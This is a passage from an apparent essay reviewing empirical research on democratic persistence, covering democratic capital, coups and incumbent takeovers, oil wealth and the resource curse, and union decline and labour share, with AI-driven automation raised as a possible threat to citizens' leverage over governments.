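Persson and Tabellini offer the most direct test of whether past democracy protects present democracy. They assembled data on about 150 countries over as many as 150 years, and gave each country a stock of *democratic capital* that grows in democratic years and shrinks in autocratic ones. If *r* is the yearly rate of depreciation, the stock *z* is

*z* this year = (1 − *r*) × *z* last year + *r* × *D*,

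where *D* is 1 in a democracy and 0 in an autocracy. The stock starts at zero and can approach 1 but never quite reach it.

The value of *r* that best fitted the record of regime changes was between 1% and 6%, depending on the other controls. After 50 years of unbroken democracy, a country's stock is about 0.4 at 1% and 0.95 at 6%. Under a dictatorship, half of the stock disappears in 69 years at 1% and in 11 years at 6%.

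A second stock, foreign democratic capital, depends on how democratic other countries are, with nearby ones counting for more.

For an average country, raising the stock of domestic democratic capital from 0 to 1 would cut the yearly risk of leaving democracy by almost two percentage points, a large drop when the average risk is only 2–3%. By these estimates, with *r* at 1%, the first 40 years of democracy protect a country about as much as doubling its income. Foreign democratic capital matters at least as much. The spread of democracy around Europe between 1970 and 2000 lowered the risk for a typical European country by almost another two points. That protection would weaken if AI undermined democracy in many countries at once.

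These estimates support persistence, but the domestic effect changed sign when Persson and Tabellini used country fixed effects, so that more experience of democracy seemed to make breakdown more likely. They suspect the sample is responsible, because this method drops every democracy that never broke down. The method also partly builds in the reversal. If a country was democratic only once and then broke down, the breakdown came in its last year of democracy, when its stock of democratic experience was highest. Comparisons within countries therefore don't support the original estimate, but this result isn't evidence that experience is harmful.

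The other problem is that only the current spell of democracy seems to count. Capital left over from earlier spells had no clear effect on the risk of breakdown, and capital built up during the current spell was almost impossible to distinguish from the democracy's age.

Age can appear to protect democracies even if no democracy becomes safer over time. If half of all new democracies were fragile, with a 10% yearly risk of collapse, and half were sturdy, with a 0.5% risk, the average risk would start at 5.25%. After 20 years, most of the fragile ones would have collapsed, and the average risk among the survivors would be 1.6%. Persson and Tabellini tested for such hidden differences and found no clear sign of them in their fuller models, but the test relies on assumptions about their form.

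Even if democratic capital is real, it may protect democracy only when citizens have leverage. In Persson and Tabellini's theory, democratic capital makes citizens value democracy more, and the chance that a democracy survives a coup attempt equals the share of citizens who come out to defend it. Surveys in about 60 countries give the first claim some support, since people with more domestic and foreign democratic capital were more likely to agree that democracy is the best system. For the second, Persson and Tabellini assume, as Weingast and Fearon do, that enough people acting together can win, but automated forces could make that untrue.

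### Age, coups and elected incumbents

Milan Svolik's *Authoritarian Reversals and Democratic Consolidation* (2008) separates democracies that last because they have become secure, or *consolidated*, from those that have been lucky so far. Nobody can observe consolidation directly, so his model estimates the probability that each democracy is consolidated. Richer countries were more likely to consolidate, and countries with certain authoritarian pasts were less likely to. Recessions affected when unconsolidated democracies fell, but wealth and an authoritarian past did not. Svolik also found that earlier studies had underestimated the risk to young democracies and overestimated the risk to old ones.

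His later article, *Which Democracies Will Last?* (2015), qualifies this encouraging result for old democracies by separating military coups from takeovers by elected incumbents. The risk of a coup drops sharply and lastingly once a democracy reaches a certain age, but the risk of an incumbent takeover does not.

Shared expectations can explain the difference. Officers in an old democracy expect one another not to join a coup, but an incumbent already holds office legally, and each step towards a takeover may look like ordinary politics. Since Bermeo found that incumbents have become the more common threat, the age of the rich democracies is less reassuring than their long record without coups suggests. But few incumbents have taken over very old, rich democracies, so the data provide little evidence of how often such attempts would succeed there.

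### How often a slide stops

*How Democracies Prevail* (2021), by Vanessa Boese and colleagues at V-Dem, treats survival as two separate steps. A democracy can avoid a substantial decline altogether or, failing that, stop the decline before it ends in breakdown. Since 1900, most democracies have been good at avoiding declines, but once one had begun, only about one in five avoided breakdown. The paper counts 59 such declines after 1993, 36 of which had led to breakdown by the time it was written.

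Higher income was associated with avoiding a democratic decline, but not with stopping one. Strong courts and a history of strong democratic institutions were associated with both. If that pattern is causal, it supports the institutional persistence view, because institutions still mattered after wealth had stopped helping. But courts that have kept their independence may simply be a sign that the incumbent is weak.

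Half of the recent backsliders in Kaufman's count remained electoral democracies, which is a much more hopeful result. Part of the difference comes from the choice of cases and period. Another V-Dem study, *When Autocratization Is Reversed* (2025), finds that 52% of declines since 1900 turned into recoveries, as did 73% of those in the last 30 years. It includes declines that began in autocracies and recoveries that came after a breakdown, so a country can count as a failure in the 2021 study and a success in this one. The recoveries are a less reliable guide than the declines to what would happen if citizens had no leverage, since many recoveries depended on mass protests or on elections that incumbents didn't dare to steal.

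Inequality seems to make democratic decline more likely. In *Income Inequality and the Erosion of Democracy in the Twenty-First Century* (2025), Eli Rau and Susan Stokes find that it is one of the strongest predictors of where democracy erodes. Even rich and long-established democracies are at risk if they are very unequal. This is bad news if automation concentrates income, but it doesn't necessarily support the theory that elites end democracy to avoid taxes. Unequal countries may also have more angry voters who are willing to back a leader who attacks the courts. The danger would then come through elections, and people keep their votes when they lose their jobs.

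Concentrated business power may be a separate risk. Katic and Mizruchi (2025), in *Enemy of the (democratic) state*, studied 120 countries from 1988 to 2010 and found less democracy where a few large firms dominated the economy. Income, growth and inequality were not significant predictors in most of their models. They argue that a few big firms can agree on political goals more easily, much as a smaller elite has less trouble with free riders in Acemoglu and Robinson's contest. They also found signs that political connections and corruption strengthen the effect. They acknowledge that causation might run the other way, because autocrats may prefer an economy of a few large firms they can control.

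### Do the ratings exaggerate the decline?

The evidence on slow erosion depends heavily on expert judgement, because a court's loss of independence is harder to observe than a coup. V-Dem asks several specialists about each country and combines their answers statistically. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties, uses its own analysts and advisers. Its *Freedom in the World 2025* reported that freedom had declined in 2024 for the nineteenth year in a row, worsening in 60 countries and improving in 34.

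Freedom House rated the United States "Free" for 2024, with 84 points out of 100, down from 94 in 2010. V-Dem moved the country out of its liberal democracy category for 2025. These ratings don't contradict each other, because they cover different years and a country can be "Free" without being a liberal democracy in V-Dem's sense.

Andrew Little and Anne Meng's *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024) questions whether democracy has really declined worldwide. They collected indicators that require less judgement than experts' scores, such as how often incumbents lose elections, how large their majorities are, whether they evade term limits, and how many journalists are jailed or killed. These indicators showed little sign of a global decline over the previous decade. Experts may have given lower scores to similar behaviour because they had become more pessimistic, perhaps due to constant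 news about backsliding.

V-Dem researchers led by Carl Henrik Knutsen replied in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (2024) that they had tested for growing pessimism among their experts and found little evidence of it. They argued that supposedly objective indicators also depend on researchers' choices and miss much of what matters. Michael Miller argued in *How Little and Meng's Objective Approach Fails in Democracies* (2024) that the indicators work especially badly within democracies, where backsliding happens.

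The critics seem right about individual countries. Poland's Law and Justice party spent eight years weakening the courts before it lost power after the 2023 election, and someone who counted only incumbent defeats would see a healthy democracy. Little and Meng's point is stronger for small changes in the world average, which could easily reflect changing standards. A slight fall in that average is therefore weak evidence that democracy has begun a long-delayed decline. Steady election results are also weak evidence that democracy persists, since a captured democracy would produce them too.

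### Wealth that came with jobs

None of these studies can show whether total income or the value of human labour protected democracy, because the two rose together. In nearly every rich democracy in the data, people earned most of the country's income by working.

A democracy might have an income of $20,000 a head in 1985 dollars, of which $12,000 comes from work. Suppose automation then doubles total income to $40,000 but cuts income from work to $2,700. If total income protects democracy, the country is far above the Argentine threshold and its democracy is at little risk. If income from work protects it, the country resembles one with a total income of $4,500, where 60% comes from work. Democracies at that level of total income broke down at a rate of 1.9% a year in Przeworski and Limongi's data. At that rate, about 83% would survive ten years and 15% would survive a hundred.

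Both interpretations could fit the post-war record equally well if labour's share of income was about the same everywhere. It varied somewhat, and Houle found that democracies were more likely to break down where capital took a larger share of manufacturing income, which favours the second interpretation. But factories still couldn't run without workers, either in those countries or in rich democracies with low union density. Researchers can at least use the latter to test whether weaker labour organisation goes with more antidemocratic voting.

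Adding more controls can't solve this problem, because no statistical method can estimate the effect of a combination that hardly ever occurs in the data. Estimates of how a democracy's age affects its survival have the same limitation. Every old democracy grew old while its government needed taxpayers and, for much of the time, soldiers, so the protection that seems to come from age may have depended on that need. The closest exceptions are oil states, which can have high incomes without needing much labour, but Przeworski and Limongi left out the six countries that got at least half their income from oil.

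## Oil wealth as a test

In an oil state, a small number of engineers and drillers can produce most of the government's revenue, which comes close to separating national wealth from citizens' leverage. The six oil states that Przeworski and Limongi left out of their data are all on the Arabian Peninsula, and none has become a democracy.

### How oil could keep rulers in power

Middle East specialists call such a country a *rentier state*. A rent is income far above the cost of earning it. In Hazem Beblawi's 1987 definition, foreigners pay the rent, the state receives it directly, and only a few people help generate it. The *resource curse* is a broader term for the harm resource wealth may do, including slow growth and civil war. Here it means only the claim that oil makes a country less likely to be democratic.

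Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, collects the proposed explanations for how it might. Kings in early modern England and France had to bargain with representative assemblies because they needed taxes, but a ruler with oil revenue can avoid this. Oil also pays for patronage, such as public jobs and subsidies, which can keep people content and make business and civic groups dependent on the state. It can pay for repression too. Finally, growth based on oil may create few of the specialised jobs that give workers bargaining power.

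Only some of these mechanisms involve leverage. Low taxes and a shortage of skilled jobs reduce citizens' leverage because the ruler needs less from them. Patronage and repression depend on the ruler having more money, and they could work even on people whose labour was still valuable. So even a solid finding that oil hinders democracy might reflect the ruler's wealth more than citizens' loss of leverage.

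Ross found modest support for the tax, patronage and repression mechanisms. Countries that relied more on taxing people and companies were more democratic a year later, and controlling for this reduced oil's estimated effect by 17%. But the link faded when he looked two or three years ahead, and John Waterbury had already argued that heavy taxes in the Middle East provoked revolts without producing demands for democracy. Oil exporters also spent more on their armed forces, though they didn't employ more soldiers. Controlling for military spending reduced oil's estimated effect by only 6%.

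Exports of food and other farm goods, which take far more workers to produce than oil does, showed no antidemocratic effect. This fits the leverage theory, although farm exports also bring governments much less money.

### Does oil hinder democracy at all?

Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, scoring democracy from 0 to 10 and controlling for income, religion, earlier regime and other factors. He estimated that oil lowered the democracy score by 1.5 points in a country where oil exports equalled about 45% of national income, as in Nigeria or Kuwait. The effect shrank by about 60% when he controlled for other distinctive features of the Arabian Peninsula, but it remained statistically significant. He reported in a footnote that it was no longer significant with country fixed effects.

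In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged the view that oil harms democracy by comparing countries with themselves over time, using data going back as far as 1800. Of the 53 countries they examined that relied on oil or minerals, only eight seemed to become less democratic as their reliance grew. In 19, democracy and reliance rose together, and the other 26 showed no clear pattern. Haber and Menaldo also ran statistical models covering up to 163 countries and found no harm from oil and sometimes a slight benefit.

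Andersen and Ross (2014) replied in *The Big Oil Change*, using the same data. Oil countries became somewhat more democratic after the mid-1970s, but countries without oil democratized much more, and comparing an oil country only with its own past misses this difference. Most of the two centuries of data are also uninformative. No country produced $100 worth of oil per person (in 2007 dollars) before 1918, and only four did in 1949. Foreign companies kept much of the profit until the 1970s, when governments seized their assets or forced them to accept new contracts. By one estimate, governments' share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974.

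Andersen and Ross found that oil had no effect on the yearly chance of a transition to democracy before 1980 but a large effect afterwards.

| Period | Under $100 of oil per person | Over $100 | Over $500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940–1980 | 1.67% | 1.74% | 1.90% |
| 1981–2002 | 3.70% | 1.56% | 0.74% |

At the later rates, 56% of autocracies with little oil would become democratic within 22 years, but only 15% of the major producers.

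The timing fits the nationalisation explanation, but Andersen and Ross concede that they can't prove it without better data on when each government took control. The gap also opened during a wave of democratisation that largely didn't reach the Middle East, perhaps partly for other reasons. The size of the effect depends heavily on the chosen start date. About $2,600 more oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score over five years by one point out of 100 if the effect starts after 1980, and by 4.7 points if it starts after 1984.

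Tsui (2011), in *More Oil, Less Democracy*, used the size and timing of oil discoveries, which depend largely on geology, to estimate oil's effect on democracy. A discovery of 100 billion barrels, roughly Iraq's original endowment, left a country's democracy score almost 20 percentage points below trend after 30 years. The estimates were less precise when he measured oil per person, so he suggests that politicians may care about the total. That would fit Acemoglu and Robinson's contest, in which a bigger prize makes the elite fight harder.

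Governments influence where companies explore for oil, so oil discoveries aren't random. Cassidy (2019), in *The Long-Run Effects of Oil Wealth on Development*, avoids this problem by using the location of sedimentary basins, where oil can form. He finds that oil impedes democracy even though it raises income per head. Any benefit to democracy from that extra income therefore doesn't seem large enough to offset the harm.

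*Oil, Democracy, and Context* (Ahmadov 2013), a meta-analysis combining the results of many studies, finds a negative association between oil and democracy worldwide, though it varies between regions. Latin America seems to be an exception. According to *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?*, which draws on Thad Dunning's work, oil-rich countries there have been more democratic on average than their neighbours. Dunning's explanation, in *Crude Democracy* (2008), is that oil lets an elected government spend on the poor without taxing the rich, which gives the rich in very unequal countries less reason to fear elections.

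The most persuasive recent evidence comes from countries that were running out of oil. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) studied 36 producers whose output per person peaked and then fell for at least ten years. Before the peak, their democracy scores followed the group's average trend. Fifteen years after it, their scores were about 9 percentage points above that trend, or 13 points in countries whose output peaked after 1980.

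Government revenue fell by about 10% of national income in the first ten years after the peaks, while pro-democracy protests increased and elections became more competitive. Some other event at the same time could explain these changes, but that is less likely because nothing changed before the peaks. Together with the evidence from geology, this makes a good case that oil has hindered democratisation since about 1980.

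### Does oil end democracies?

Oil could produce all these patterns without ending any democracies. If *b*, the yearly chance of leaving democracy, were 2% everywhere, and *a*, the yearly chance of entering it, took the later values in the table, 65% of countries with little oil would eventually be democracies, but only 27% of major producers. The whole gap would come from autocracies with major oil production democratizing less often. If so, losing leverage hinders new democracies from arising but doesn't necessarily destroy existing ones.

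Many studies can't test this, because they estimate a single effect of oil for democracies and autocracies together. Ross did so in 2001, although he noted that oil had done no visible harm to democracy in Norway, Britain or the United States. Haber and Menaldo's main models also combine the two. Andersen and Ross kept that approach so that they could answer Haber and Menaldo directly, but said it was the wrong way to model oil, because other research had found no average effect on democracies.

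In *The Political Resource Curse*, Wiens, Poast and Clark (2014) used data on 166 countries to test whether the effect of oil and mineral income depends on whether a country was democratic the year before. Their estimates imply that a rise in resource income equal to 10% of national income lowers an autocracy's odds of being a democracy the next year by about 40%. The same rise lowers a democracy's odds of remaining one by 2–3%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

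Studies using other methods reach the same conclusion. Tsui (2011), in a column also called *More oil, less democracy*, reports that oil discoveries had essentially no effect on countries that were already democratic. *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy* compares 12 oil countries with weighted combinations of similar countries that had no oil shock. Most of the 12 became less democratic in the long run, but those that had been highly democratic before the shock did not. In *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (2013), Ross also narrows his claim, concluding that oil makes authoritarian regimes more durable.

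This favors institutional persistence, but the evidence is weaker than the agreement suggests. By a rough calculation from the standard errors of Wiens and colleagues, the same rise in resource income could still increase a democracy's odds of breakdown by about a third. More importantly, every country they identified as averaging at least a quarter of its national income from resources was an autocracy. They classed Norway as lightly dependent. Their result for democracies therefore comes from countries that earned most of their income in other ways.

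Researchers also disagree somewhat about why democracies seem to be safe. The meta-analysis *Oil, Democracy, and Context* suggests that a country's previous regime matters less than its wider economic and political institutions. In *Oil "Rents" and Political Development*, Brooks and Kurtz describe another line of research, in which oil stabilises whatever regime is in place. If that is right, oil money may have helped democracies survive by paying for things voters like, and their record is weak evidence of how well institutions hold up without such help.

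### Norway, Venezuela and Botswana

All Norwegian adults could vote by 1913, decades before the country's first big oil discovery in 1969, so elected governments decided what to do with the money. They taxed oil profits at 78%, put most of the proceeds into a national fund, and now aim to spend only about 3% of the fund's value a year. As the persistence view predicts, institutions that predated the oil determined who controlled the wealth.

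But Norwegians also kept nearly all their leverage. Oil and gas support fewer than one in ten jobs, taxes on the rest of the economy pay for most public spending, and both men and women are liable for military service. A long democratic history probably also helped by building up democratic capital. Besley and Persson (2016), in *Democratic Values and Institutions*, argue that democratic values and institutions strengthen each other. As in Persson and Tabellini's theory, however, the values work through citizens' resistance, which requires leverage.

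Venezuela wasn't much more reliant on oil than Norway. By Ross's figures for 1995, fuel exports were 19% of national income in Venezuela and 13% in Norway. Venezuela was already a major exporter when its dictatorship fell in 1958, so oil didn't prevent democracy. This is consistent with Andersen and Ross, since the government nationalised the industry only in 1976. For decades, the main parties used oil revenue to satisfy unions, business and the army at the same time.

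Oil prices collapsed in the 1980s, and riots and two attempted coups followed in Venezuela. Hugo Chávez, who had led one of the coups, won the presidency in 1998 and began removing the limits on his power. When oil workers went on strike in 2002 to force him out, he dismissed about 18,000 of them and stayed in power. High oil prices then paid for popular social programmes. After the 2024 election, his successor, Nicolás Maduro, was able to stay in office even though tally sheets collected by the opposition showed that he had lost.

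The slump did as much damage as the boom, and Norway went through the same fall in prices without a political crisis. This weakens the determinist argument that the failure, after 40 years of democracy, was a delayed effect of oil. The case does show that an oil democracy can fail, which Wiens and colleagues could hardly have found in their data because it ends in 2006.

Botswana relied on minerals more than either country relied on oil. In 1995 its mineral exports, mostly diamonds, equalled 35% of national income. It held its first general election in 1965, only two years before prospectors found the first large diamond deposit. One party then won every election for decades. In 2024, during a slump in diamond sales, voters cut the party from 38 seats to 4, and the president conceded before officials had finished counting.

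Botswana is probably the best case for persistence in the oil and minerals literature, because its government had a large income from diamonds and still left office when it lost an election. However, that income was falling at the time, much as Andersen and colleagues would predict. The cross-national studies also miss the case almost entirely. Wiens and colleagues measured income from fuels and metals, which leaves out diamonds. They also used a classification that generally counts a country as a democracy only after a ruling party has lost an election, so Botswana appears in their data as an autocracy.

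### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Oil wealth removes much less of people's leverage over their rulers than advanced AI could. Even where oil provides most of the state's revenue, rulers need people to pump the oil and to guard the regime. In late 1978, a strike by Iranian oil workers cut off most of the country's exports. Within months the army stopped defending the shah, who had spent heavily on it, and he fell. Andersen and colleagues list buying the armed forces' loyalty among the ways oil protects autocrats. A ruler with automated weapons might need to buy loyalty only from the few people who controlled them.

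Oil states also depend on human labour abroad. Saudi Arabia can buy aircraft, software and engineering because people in other countries produce them, and oil is valuable because those countries' economies use it. Oil states are exceptions because most governments still need workers, but advanced AI could reduce that need in other countries too.

These differences affect the two main findings in opposite ways. If a partial loss of citizens' leverage helps keep autocracies in place, a larger loss would probably help more. But democracies that survived an oil boom did so while their citizens still worked, paid taxes and could refuse to fight, so their survival is much weaker evidence about a country where none of these would give citizens leverage.

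People who lose their leverage don't necessarily become poor. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) compares AI-funded governments to rentier states, as do writers who warn of an "intelligence curse". It wrongly claims that most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Both monarchies provide citizens with public jobs, free health care and subsidies, while foreigners do much of the work. But citizens cannot vote the government out.

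Oil and AI also differ in ownership, since governments own most of the world's oil and private companies own most advanced AI. By Dunning's reasoning, state-owned oil can make democracy safer because voters can benefit from it without taking anything from the rich. Income from privately owned AI would have the opposite effect, because voters could get a share only by taxing the owners. Norway avoided much of this conflict by claiming the resources under its seabed for the state in 1963, before anyone had found oil there.

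## Rich democracies after the decline of unions and labour share

In the rich democracies of Europe, North America and East Asia, elections were mostly well established before workers' bargaining power began to fall, and nearly all of these countries still hold free elections decades later. By contrast, few oil states were democracies when their governments stopped needing much from their people. People who expect institutions to persist cite the record of the rich democracies more often than any other.

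### How much bargaining power workers lost

*Union density* is the percentage of employees who belong to a union. The OECD's *Membership of unions and employers' organisations, and bargaining coverage* reports that average density across its 38 mostly rich member countries fell from 30% in 1985 to 15% in 2023–24. Density rose in only a few countries, including Iceland, where 90% of employees are union members.

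| Country | Union density at its peak (approximate) | Recent density |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A third (mid-1950s) | 9.9% (2024) |
| Britain | Over half (1979) | 22.0% (2024) |
| Germany | 36% (1991, after reunification) | 16.3% (2019) |
| Japan | 56% (1949) | 16% (2024) |
| South Korea | Just under 20% (1989) | 13.0% (2023) |
| Sweden | Over 80% (mid-1990s) | Over 60% (2024) |

The recent American, British, German and Korean figures come from the Japan Institute for Labour Policy and Training's *Trade Union Density Rate of Selected Countries*. Older series count members in different ways, so the peak figures are less exact.

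Union density is only a rough measure of leverage. About one French employee in ten belongs to a union, but collective agreements cover nearly all of them, and French unions can still stop the trains. Across the OECD, the share of employees covered by these agreements fell less steeply than membership, from 47% in 1985 to about 34%. According to Cazes, Garnero and colleagues at the OECD, changes in the make-up of the workforce explain less than half of the fall in membership, so factory closures can't be the only cause.

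Strikes have declined too. In the United States, stoppages involving at least 1,000 workers led to the loss of 52.8 million working days in 1970 and 16.7 million in 2023, the highest total since 2000. Britain lost 29.5 million days in 1979 and about 2.5 million in 2022, a high total by recent standards. Japan lost nearly 10 million in 1974 and now loses a few thousand a year.

The *labour share* is the part of national income paid to workers as wages and benefits. *Productivity and Costs* (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026) reports that the US labour share was 52.8% of non-farm business output in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. It was 65% in the early 1950s, according to Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of a job-search company. The Bureau's labour share index fell another 0.7% in the third quarter, which implies a share of about 52.4%.

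American unions declined long before the labour share did. By 2000, union density had fallen from a third to about 13%, but the labour share was still 63.9% at the start of that year, according to the newsletter Popular Information. That figure seems to come from an older version of the data, so the comparison is approximate. It still suggests that most of the fall in the labour share took place in the last 25 years.

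### Why estimates of the labour share differ

A broader American measure is employees' pay as a share of all income earned in the country. It peaked at about 58% around 1970 and was 49.6% in the third quarter of 2026. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) says the country is heading for its first year below half since records began in 1929. But 1929 was also below half, at 49.5%, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Shares of gross domestic income*.

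Many more American workers were farmers and shopkeepers in 1929 than now. Their earnings don't count as employees' pay, so a measure of labour's share based on that pay left out much of what people earned by working. Statisticians who want to include the self-employed have to guess how much of their income is pay for work and how much is a return on the farm or shop. The Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes that they earn the same per hour as employees. *On Measuring the Labour Income Share*, which examines British data, advises against that assumption without strong evidence for it. Michael Elsby and colleagues (2013) attribute about a third of the fall in the main American measure to the way statisticians estimate these earnings.

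Housing is another source of disagreement, because rent goes almost entirely to owners. Gutiérrez and Piton (2020), in *Revisiting the Global Decline of the (Non-Housing) Labor Share*, put labour's share of housing income at about 6%, compared with 66% in the rest of the corporate sector. If housing grew from 5% to 10% of the total, the combined labour share would fall from 63% to 60% even if employers didn't change what they paid. Economists had tried to avoid this problem by looking only at corporations, but countries define corporations differently in their national accounts. Dwellings make up 1% of corporate fixed assets in the United States and 30% in France, where the figures include social housing.

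Gutiérrez and Piton found that between 1970 and 2015 the labour share, adjusted for housing and self-employment, fell in the United States and Canada, rose in Britain and stayed roughly stable in France, Germany, Italy and Japan. A study that starts in 1980 instead of 1970 finds a decline in continental Europe and Japan, because the share there rose steeply in the 1970s and fell back in the 1980s.

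Depreciation, the cost of replacing worn-out equipment, also affects the measured labour share. Suppose a firm's income is 100, of which 60 goes on wages and 10 on replacing machines. Workers get 60% of the gross income, but 67% of the 90 left after depreciation. If the firm switches to software that wears out faster, replacement might cost 14.5 and wages fall to 57. The gross share has dropped by three points, but workers still get 67% of the net income. Cho, Hwang and Schreyer (2017), in *Has the labour share declined*, found a small fall in the gross share across OECD countries over two decades, and little or no fall in the net share. The World Economic Forum (2015) reports that Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman found that both had fallen.

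The best measure of the labour share depends on the theory. Labour's share of business output, excluding housing, better indicates workers' bargaining position with employers. Its share of net income, including rent, is more relevant to how much the rich can spend on politics or lose through taxation. The first measure did not collapse generally. In Britain, Germany and Japan, it held steady or rose, at least until 2015, even though union density fell by more than half. Workers there became less organised, but their work did not become much less valuable to employers.

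### Do unions still protect democracy?

Ahlquist and Ntounias (2026), in *Labor Unions Are Not the "Bulwark of Democracy"*, distinguish two ways in which unions could protect democracy. *Prevention* means making antidemocratic politicians less likely to win power. Unions might do this over decades by reducing inequality, getting working-class people to vote and teaching members to argue and make decisions together. *Resistance* means organising opposition once a government has begun to dismantle democracy. This happens over days or months, and a small union in the ports or power stations might resist more effectively than a large one elsewhere.

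To test whether organised labour keeps voters from supporting dangerous parties, *Can Democracy Outlast Its Material Foundations?* examined the most recent parliamentary elections in 34 European democracies. Neither union density nor the coverage of collective agreements was meaningfully correlated with the vote for anti-establishment parties, which was typically around 20%. Not all such parties are antidemocratic, and the paper's list left out Hungary's Fidesz and Poland's Law and Justice, presumably because both had been in government. But adding those two parties didn't change the conclusion, and neither did using five other ways of identifying dangerous parties. In some versions of the test, these parties did slightly better in more unionised countries.

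This is good evidence against a large protective effect, but it can't rule out a modest one, because with 34 elections an observed correlation of zero is compatible with a true correlation of about −0.3.

Surveys of individual voters support the same conclusion. Among Americans without a college degree who voted for a major-party candidate in 2024, 55% of union members and 54% of non-members chose Donald Trump. In Germany's 2025 election, blue-collar union members voted for the far-right AfD at a higher rate than other blue-collar workers, although union leaders had tried to dissuade them. We can't tell from these figures how the same people would have voted without a union, but the figures make it hard to believe that membership now does much to turn workers against such candidates.

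To study resistance to backsliding, Ahlquist and Ntounias examined 11 episodes since 2000, six in OECD countries (Greece, Hungary, Israel, Mexico, Poland and the United States) and five elsewhere (Brazil, Ecuador, El Salvador, India and Turkey). V-Dem asks its country experts which groups a regime relies on and which are actively mobilising against it. No episode had a majority of experts naming unions as important opponents, and in Poland and Mexico a majority named them as supporters of the government.

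V-Dem's answer option is "urban working classes, including labor unions", so the experts were judging a broader group than unions. Some experts also seem to have confused the regime with the party in office, since their answers for the United States and Brazil changed abruptly when the presidency changed hands. Still, if unions had led the resistance in several of these countries, the experts would probably have noticed it in at least one.

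Unions may hold back because they could lose legal privileges they won when they were strong, such as automatic collection of dues, seats on company boards and, in Belgium and several Nordic countries, a role in running unemployment insurance. Ahlquist and Ntounias argue that unions now depend heavily on these privileges. A hostile government can take them away, so union leaders have a reason to accommodate it. Public-sector unions are especially exposed because the government is also their members' employer.

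This finding is awkward for theories of persistence. The privileges are institutions that outlived the strength that produced them. They have kept the organisations alive, but may have made them less willing to fight. Courts or public broadcasters in an automated economy could likewise survive but depend on the goodwill of the government they are supposed to restrain.

The German union federation ADGB is an extreme example. In 1920 it helped organise the general strike that defeated an attempted coup against the Weimar Republic. In 1933, much weakened, it declared itself neutral towards the Nazi government and took part in the official May Day parades. Stormtroopers seized its offices the next day.

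### South Korea in December 2024

South Korea's recent experience was very different. On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Within hours, according to Ahlquist and Ntounias, the Korean Confederation of Trade Unions worked with parties and civic groups to mobilise a general strike. Only about 13% of Korean employees belong to a union, but the confederation is strong in important industries and has a tradition of independence from the state.

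The strike probably didn't defeat martial law. Legislators climbed fences to get into the Assembly building and voted to end martial law about two and a half hours after the declaration, before workers could have stopped much production. Crowds had gathered outside, and many of the soldiers seemed reluctant to use force. Yoon lifted martial law before dawn. The unions mattered more in the following days, when they joined the protests demanding his removal. The Assembly impeached him on 14 December, and the Constitutional Court removed him the following April.

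Resistance can therefore succeed where union density is low, but this case still involved leverage in its most direct form, because soldiers hesitated. Automated troops might not. Yoon also made resistance easier by declaring martial law on television, which told everyone at once that the president had broken the rules. This is the kind of public signal Fearon thinks citizens need. The German unions of 1920 also faced a sudden coup, whereas those of 1933 faced a chancellor who had taken office legally. Unions may be better at opposing coups than gradual takeovers.

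### Was the decline harmless, or slow to do harm?

Perhaps democracy needed organised workers to get started but could do without them once it was established. Or perhaps the decline of unions did weaken democracy, but only after a lag. Ahlquist and Ntounias say they don't try to settle whether union decline caused backsliding, and their evidence couldn't settle it, because nearly all of it comes from after the decline. If strong unions once kept antidemocratic politicians out of power, a comparison of today's weakened unions might still find what they found.

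The timing gives little support to the idea of a lag. American unions were at their strongest in the 1950s, when Southern states still kept most Black citizens from voting. The country became more democratic over the next two decades as union density fell, and V-Dem stopped classifying it as a liberal democracy only for 2025, some 70 years after the peak. With the same lag, a British decline wouldn't be due until about 2050, so Britain's record so far can neither refute nor support a theory that allows 70 years.

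Countries with weak unions have also had very different political outcomes. Union density is 5.6% in Estonia and 7.4% in Hungary, and both countries built their democracies after the fall of communism. Estonia has remained a liberal democracy, while Fidesz turned Hungary into an electoral autocracy, so something other than union strength must explain the difference.

Countries where union density stayed high fit the idea of a lag better. In 2024 density was close to or above 50% in only six OECD countries: Belgium, Denmark, Finland, Iceland, Norway and Sweden. None of them is among the six OECD backsliders in Ahlquist and Ntounias's study. However, six backsliders picked at random from the 38 members would have about a one-in-three chance of including none of these countries. The six are also rich, fairly equal and mostly small, and any of these traits might protect them. Strong unions haven't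 kept voters there away from radical parties either. The Sweden Democrats, a party with roots in the far right, won 20.5% of the vote in 2022.

Union decline could most plausibly do delayed harm to democracy by raising inequality. Strong unions narrow wage gaps, and Rau and Stokes found that unequal democracies are more likely to erode. But taxes, schools and technology also affect inequality, so union decline would be one cause among several, and a government could reduce inequality without reviving unions.

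Workers' strength may also be partly a result of democracy. Alvarez Barreno (2025), in *Do Democracies Pay Higher Wages?*, argues that political participation helps workers organise and so raises the labour share. He cites Guerriero's estimate that moving from complete dictatorship to full democracy raises labour's share by 14 to 34 percentage points. Even the lower figure is larger than the entire fall in the American labour share since the 1950s, which makes the upper one hard to believe. But if democracy does raise labour's share, voters can rebuild some of the leverage they lose, for instance through laws that make it easier to join a union, though only while employers still want workers.

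### Whose preferences policy follows

Elections can continue while economic policy serves an elite, as in Acemoglu and Robinson's model of captured democracy. The best-known evidence that this has happened in the United States is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They collected 1,779 survey questions, asked between 1981 and 2002, about proposed federal policy changes and checked whether the government made each change within four years. They then compared the outcomes with the views of people at middle incomes and at the 90th percentile, and with the positions of major interest groups.

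Middle-income opinion, affluent opinion and interest groups each seemed to influence policy when Gilens and Page considered them separately. When they put all three into one model, the affluent and the interest groups still had large effects, but the effect of middle-income opinion almost disappeared. The government made about 18% of the policy changes that one in five affluent people supported, and 45% of those that four in five supported.

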